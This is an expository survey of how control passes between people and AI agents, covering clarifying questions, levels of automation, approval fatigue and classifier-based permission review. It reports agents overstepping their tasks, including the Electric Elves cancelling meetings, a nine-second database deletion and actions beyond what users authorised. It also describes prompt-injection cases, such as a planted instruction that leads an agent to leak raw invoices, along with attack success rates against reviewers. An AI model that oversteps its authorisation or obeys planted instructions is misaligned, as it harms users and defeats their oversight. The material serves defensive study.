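Several recent benchmarks test whether agents ask useful questions. *ClarEval* (2026) makes short programming problems ambiguous by removing the goal, removing a premise or using an unclear term. It tests eleven coding agents in single exchanges and in scripted conversations, where the user may answer only part of a question or introduce a new ambiguity. In the single exchanges, the agent's only task is to write clarifying questions, so these exchanges cannot show whether it knows when to ask.

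An agent should also ask a question only when the answer is worth interrupting the user. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) presents a benchmark for coding assistants that adapt across sessions to the ways one user's requests are ambiguous. Dragan and Srinivasa similarly proposed that a robot should learn how each user steers.

Asking the user a question doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so the new module would charge customers twice. The user has never looked at those records, so they could not have warned the agent.

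Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each has five requirements that the agent can discover from the project, but the first instruction covers at most two of them, and often none. The agent can read files, run experiments and question a simulated user. It has up to four attempts, and after a failed one the user describes what went wrong, for example, that a customer was charged twice.

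Success rates for eight leading models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a complete one, even though the models could ask questions. Neither feedback over four attempts nor a mode in which the agent plans before it acts closed the gap. Most failures came from poor use of evidence. Some agents never opened the record that would have given them the answer, and others fixed the one case the user had complained about but missed the general rule.

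TiGanEval deliberately leaves out what the user doesn't know, so it provides little evidence about how much questions help when the user does know. Real work includes both situations. In 100 recorded coding sessions, the same researchers found that 56% of first instructions left out something necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. Many of the others probably had to come from the user.

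Inferring goals from a project is also riskier than inferring them from a joystick, because an attacker may be able to plant text in the project but normally has no access to the joystick. An agent could safely use the payment records to make its retry module more careful, because that leads to fewer charges. If a file in the project suggests that the user wants refunds sent to a new account, the agent should ask the user first.

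## Handing authority back and forth between human and machine

A person and a machine can trade control instead of sharing it during each movement, so that one makes a whole decision and then the other takes over. Casper does this when it carries out an action the user has accepted. Trading suits tool calls, which usually can't be blended. But somebody has to decide when control passes, and whoever receives it has to be ready.

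### Levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. In the wording usually quoted today, the computer:

1. gives no help
2. offers a full set of options
3. narrows the options to a few
4. suggests one
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves
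6. gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts
7. acts, then always informs the person
8. informs the person only if asked
9. informs the person only if it decides to
10. decides everything and ignores the person

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most when nobody is watching, because the machine no longer needs a person's approval and acts unless someone objects. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final works like level 6.

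A single level of automation is too crude to describe a system that collects information by itself but leaves the decision to a person. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore gave each of four functions its own level. The table applies this model to an agent that repairs a failed software build.

| Function | What the agent does | Level of automation |
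|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads the error logs | High |
| Analysing it | Works out which change broke the build | High |
| Choosing an action | Suggests one repair | Medium |
| Acting | Applies the repair after approval | Low |

They advise designers to set each level by its effect on the person, including workload, awareness and loss of skill, and then to check how reliable the automation is and what harm its errors could do. But for a language-model agent, a high level in the first row is riskier than it looks, because the logs may contain planted instructions.

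### Five levels for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's level by the role its user plays.

| Level | User's role | When the agent involves the user | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user leads and the agent helps | By directing the work throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | Often, since both plan and work | By taking over the agent's work at any time |
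| 3 | Consultant | When it needs advice or preferences | By pausing it and requesting changes |
| 4 | Approver | When it is stuck, needs a password or plans something consequential | By approving or rejecting |
| 5 | Observer | Never | By an emergency off-switch only |

The two scales don't correspond exactly, because Sheridan and Verplank rank ways of making a single decision, while Feng and colleagues describe a whole working relationship. An agent whose user is an approver might work at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 for a payment and level 8 for everything else.

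Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. Even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step. They propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent operates, and that testers find this level by giving the agent more and more help until it passes a set of tasks. They also note that levels are an imperfect guide to risk, because a level 4 agent that needs only a user's simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as a level 5 agent.

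*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates Claude Code from L1 to L4 depending on its mode, so one product can span most of the scale. An agent's level also depends a good deal on who is using it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) piloted a survey with options based on Feng and colleagues' levels, but participants found them slow and difficult to interpret. The final survey of 203 developers used a plain five-point scale instead. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, compared with only 2% for differences between kinds of work.

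### Adjustable autonomy and its early mistakes

With adjustable autonomy, control moves between person and machine as circumstances change. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a surgical robot that sutures a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.

Early systems treated the transfer of authority as a single choice between acting alone and handing over control completely, according to *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe (2002) describe how this approach failed in the Electric Elves, software assistants that rescheduled meetings and found speakers for their research group. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division's director. Another got no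 answer before its time limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, and a fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a strategy, a planned sequence of transfers with deadlines. For example, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide and then the agent decides. A strategy can also include a step D, which buys time by changing an arrangement with other people, such as postponing the meeting. In simplified form, the value of a strategy is:

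value = Σ P(t) × (Q(t) − W(t))

P(t) is the probability that someone makes the decision at time t. Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, which depends on who has control then. W(t) is the penalty for waiting until time t, and any D steps add their own penalty. The best strategy often moves control several times, because a person usually decides better but may not answer.

### Asking, waiting and asking again

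Suppose an agent looks after an online shop at night. At 2 a.m. it finds that a disk will be full in 15 minutes, which will stop the shop. It could delete old files, but there is a 10% chance that it would delete records the company needs, which would cost $5,000. The engineer on call would make that mistake only 1% of the time. There is a 60% chance that she answers within 15 minutes. Otherwise she is asleep until 7 a.m., and a stopped shop would lose $6,000 by then. The agent can also rent extra storage until the morning for $30.

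| Strategy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: decide at once | 10% × $5,000 | $500 |
| H(15)A: ask, wait 15 minutes, then decide | 60% × $50 + 40% × $500 | $230 |
| H: ask and wait as long as it takes | $50 + 40% × $6,000 | $2,450 |
| H(15)DH: ask, wait 15 minutes, rent storage, ask again | $50 + 40% × $30 | $62 |

The $50 is the expected cost of the engineer's own mistakes. Renting storage is the best choice because it cheaply postpones the decision until the engineer, who is the better decision-maker, wakes up. If storage cost more than $450 and she didn't answer, the agent should delete the files itself.

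The last strategy also needs a limit. If the engineer doesn't answer at 7 a.m. either, the agent might keep renting storage, like the assistant that postponed a meeting 50 times. The calculation should penalize each further delay more heavily, or a fixed rule should cap the number of delays. If the engineer misses a deadline, the agent should gain authority only for actions that somebody can undo, since an engineer who hasn't answered hasn't agreed to a deletion.

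Permissions can return on a deadline too, as they do under Parkinson and colleagues' leases.

### How ready people are to take over

A transfer works only if the person can take over in time. Researchers have measured how long this takes most often in partly self-driving cars. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to respond to a warning to take over. A car travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway covers 81 metres in that time. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet, and less time when the situation was urgent.

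Takeover times vary widely around the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A system designed for the average would leave the slowest drivers far too little time. Even with their hands back on the wheel, drivers may still not understand the traffic.

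In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments on this loss of awareness. People with more automation performed better and had less work while the system functioned. When it failed, they performed worse than people with less automation and knew less about what was going on. The damage was greatest once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions, the boundary between the second and third rows of the earlier table.

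The pattern may be weaker among professionals. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find it when they studied licensed operators in nuclear power plant simulators (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Trained crews who know their plant may keep track of it in ways that volunteers in a short experiment cannot. Most users of software agents have no comparable training in supervising them.

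Frequent switching takes time. In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Mode Switching*, Laura Herlant, Rachel Holladay and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2016) found that able-bodied users of a wheelchair-mounted arm spent about 17% of their time switching the joystick between sets of directions. Automatic switching can help, but it can also lead to conflict. In *Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Manolis Chiou, Nick Hawes and Rustam Stolkin (2021) let both the operator and the software change a mobile robot's level of autonomy, and with a real robot the two sometimes competed for control.

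Unlike a moving car, a language-model agent can usually wait while its user catches up. But the user may have much more to catch up on than a driver would, and may not realise that it is their turn. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

### How long agents run before someone steps in

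Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic reads this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions would happen anyway, because a user who has turned off approvals can only stop the agent by interrupting it.

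Watching an agent works well when it goes wrong slowly, but watching would probably not have stopped the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds.

The agent can also return control on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About a third of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches. These figures don't measure whether it stopped at the right moments.

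### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Its best-known statistic comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

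About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains some of the drop, although careless testers may also have got through more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, more than four in five approved the command even near the start, so a long series of earlier prompts cannot explain most of the failure.

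Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for agent use, which may have been higher among those who knew of a problem.

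Approval prompts often leave out information that even a careful person would need to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

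### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic's alternative is the classifier described earlier, which works in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, 1,000 artificial cases |
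|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removes about 95% of the needless blocks but more than doubles the misses. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history.

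Anthropic accepts that the classifier may be worse than carefully checking every action, but the tester study suggests that few people check that carefully. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so a typical reviewer adds almost nothing to the classifier on commands like these.

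Evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users chose between manual approval and the classifier themselves, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

The classifier does less well against attacks built to find its gaps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of coding work, and the classifier missed 12% before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. In a separate test of planted instructions, no attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so most of the resistance in that test came from the models. OpenAI's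 automatic reviewer made a larger difference, cutting the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%.

A judge that reads only the command, like a user who reads only the prompt, can't always tell what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another the project's settings make it delete the source code and its history.

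The Caper system first runs an agent's command in an isolated copy, records what the command changes, reads or tries to contact, and gives a language model a short report. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

In one set of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, including Anthropic's classifier system running on a different model. In a second set, where the harm was hidden inside tools, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. Caper blocked only 1% of harmless tasks that used the same commands. It has no network access while it tests a command, so it can detect an attempt to contact an outside service but not what the service would do in response.

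### Guards that workers defeat

Factories had a similar problem long before software agents existed. In 2006 the German accident insurers' association, then called HVBG, published a survey on how workers tamper with protective devices on machines. The association estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the devices on metalworking machines, permanently or at times, and linked about a quarter of machine accidents to bypassing. Workers often had practical reasons, such as needing to watch a process closely while setting up the machine. A robot that stops for every passer-by gives workers a similar reason to bypass its protective devices.

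ISO 14119, the standard for the interlocks that stop a machine when someone opens its guard, requires designers to consider why people might defeat them and to remove those reasons where possible. This is more useful than blaming workers, because blame doesn't remove the inconvenience that led them to defeat the interlock.

Users of software agents bypass safeguards even more readily. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The software offers these options on the screen, whereas a factory worker may have to tape down a switch and hide it from a supervisor.

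Automatic review gives people much less reason to ignore alarms, because the agent does most of the extra work that a needless block causes. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier's measured error rates imply about 8 justified blocks and 40 needless ones in 10,000 calls. A person who got five false alarms for every real one would soon stop paying attention, while the agent just tries another approach.

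That persistence is also a risk, since the other approach may be harmful too, as in Ray's tests. Some participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that agents went beyond the task without crossing any permission boundary.

### Whether fewer requests restore attention

If too many requests wear people out, fewer requests should make them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond the task, for example reading private messages.

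One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. A third group first decided whether actions in each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things, would always be allowed, always need approval or never be allowed.

| | Every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
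|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions that people approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excessive actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The second group is the clearest test because it saw the same seven excessive requests among fewer harmless ones. It was no more careful than the first. The third group was much less careful, even though its members had written the rules. They chose "always ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then usually said yes. Perhaps setting rules made them feel the risk was under control, but the study cannot confirm that.

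The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so the participants had little time to get tired. Fewer requests might still help someone who would otherwise face hundreds a day. People may also have wanted some of the "excessive" actions. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

### Whether better explanations help

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, kept the number of requests fixed and changed what people saw. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem.

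Eighty volunteers each saw one of four versions of the approval screen. The second and third versions each add information to the one before, and the fourth presents the same facts as the third, rearranged to state the action's overall effect.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
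| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the overall effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the further gain from rearranging them could be due to chance. But people took twice as long to review each request as they did with a short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, so good explanations are practical only if there are few requests.

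Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which probably kept people alert. With the short description, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests. Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous command among routine ones, refused it 13.6% of the time. The tasks and the people differed, but an explanation that works when half the requests are dangerous may help much less when only one in a thousand is.

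Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When Hossain and colleagues instead let the program behind the screen block actions automatically, the share of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. The evidence is therefore stronger for explaining requests better than for making fewer of them, and neither change makes the user a reliable final safeguard.

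People may do better when they are asked to approve a plan instead of each step, as in the systems described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they have noticed a danger, but they have evidently read it. A plan can't account for what the agent will read later, though, so approving one protects the user only if a separate program stops the agent from departing from it.
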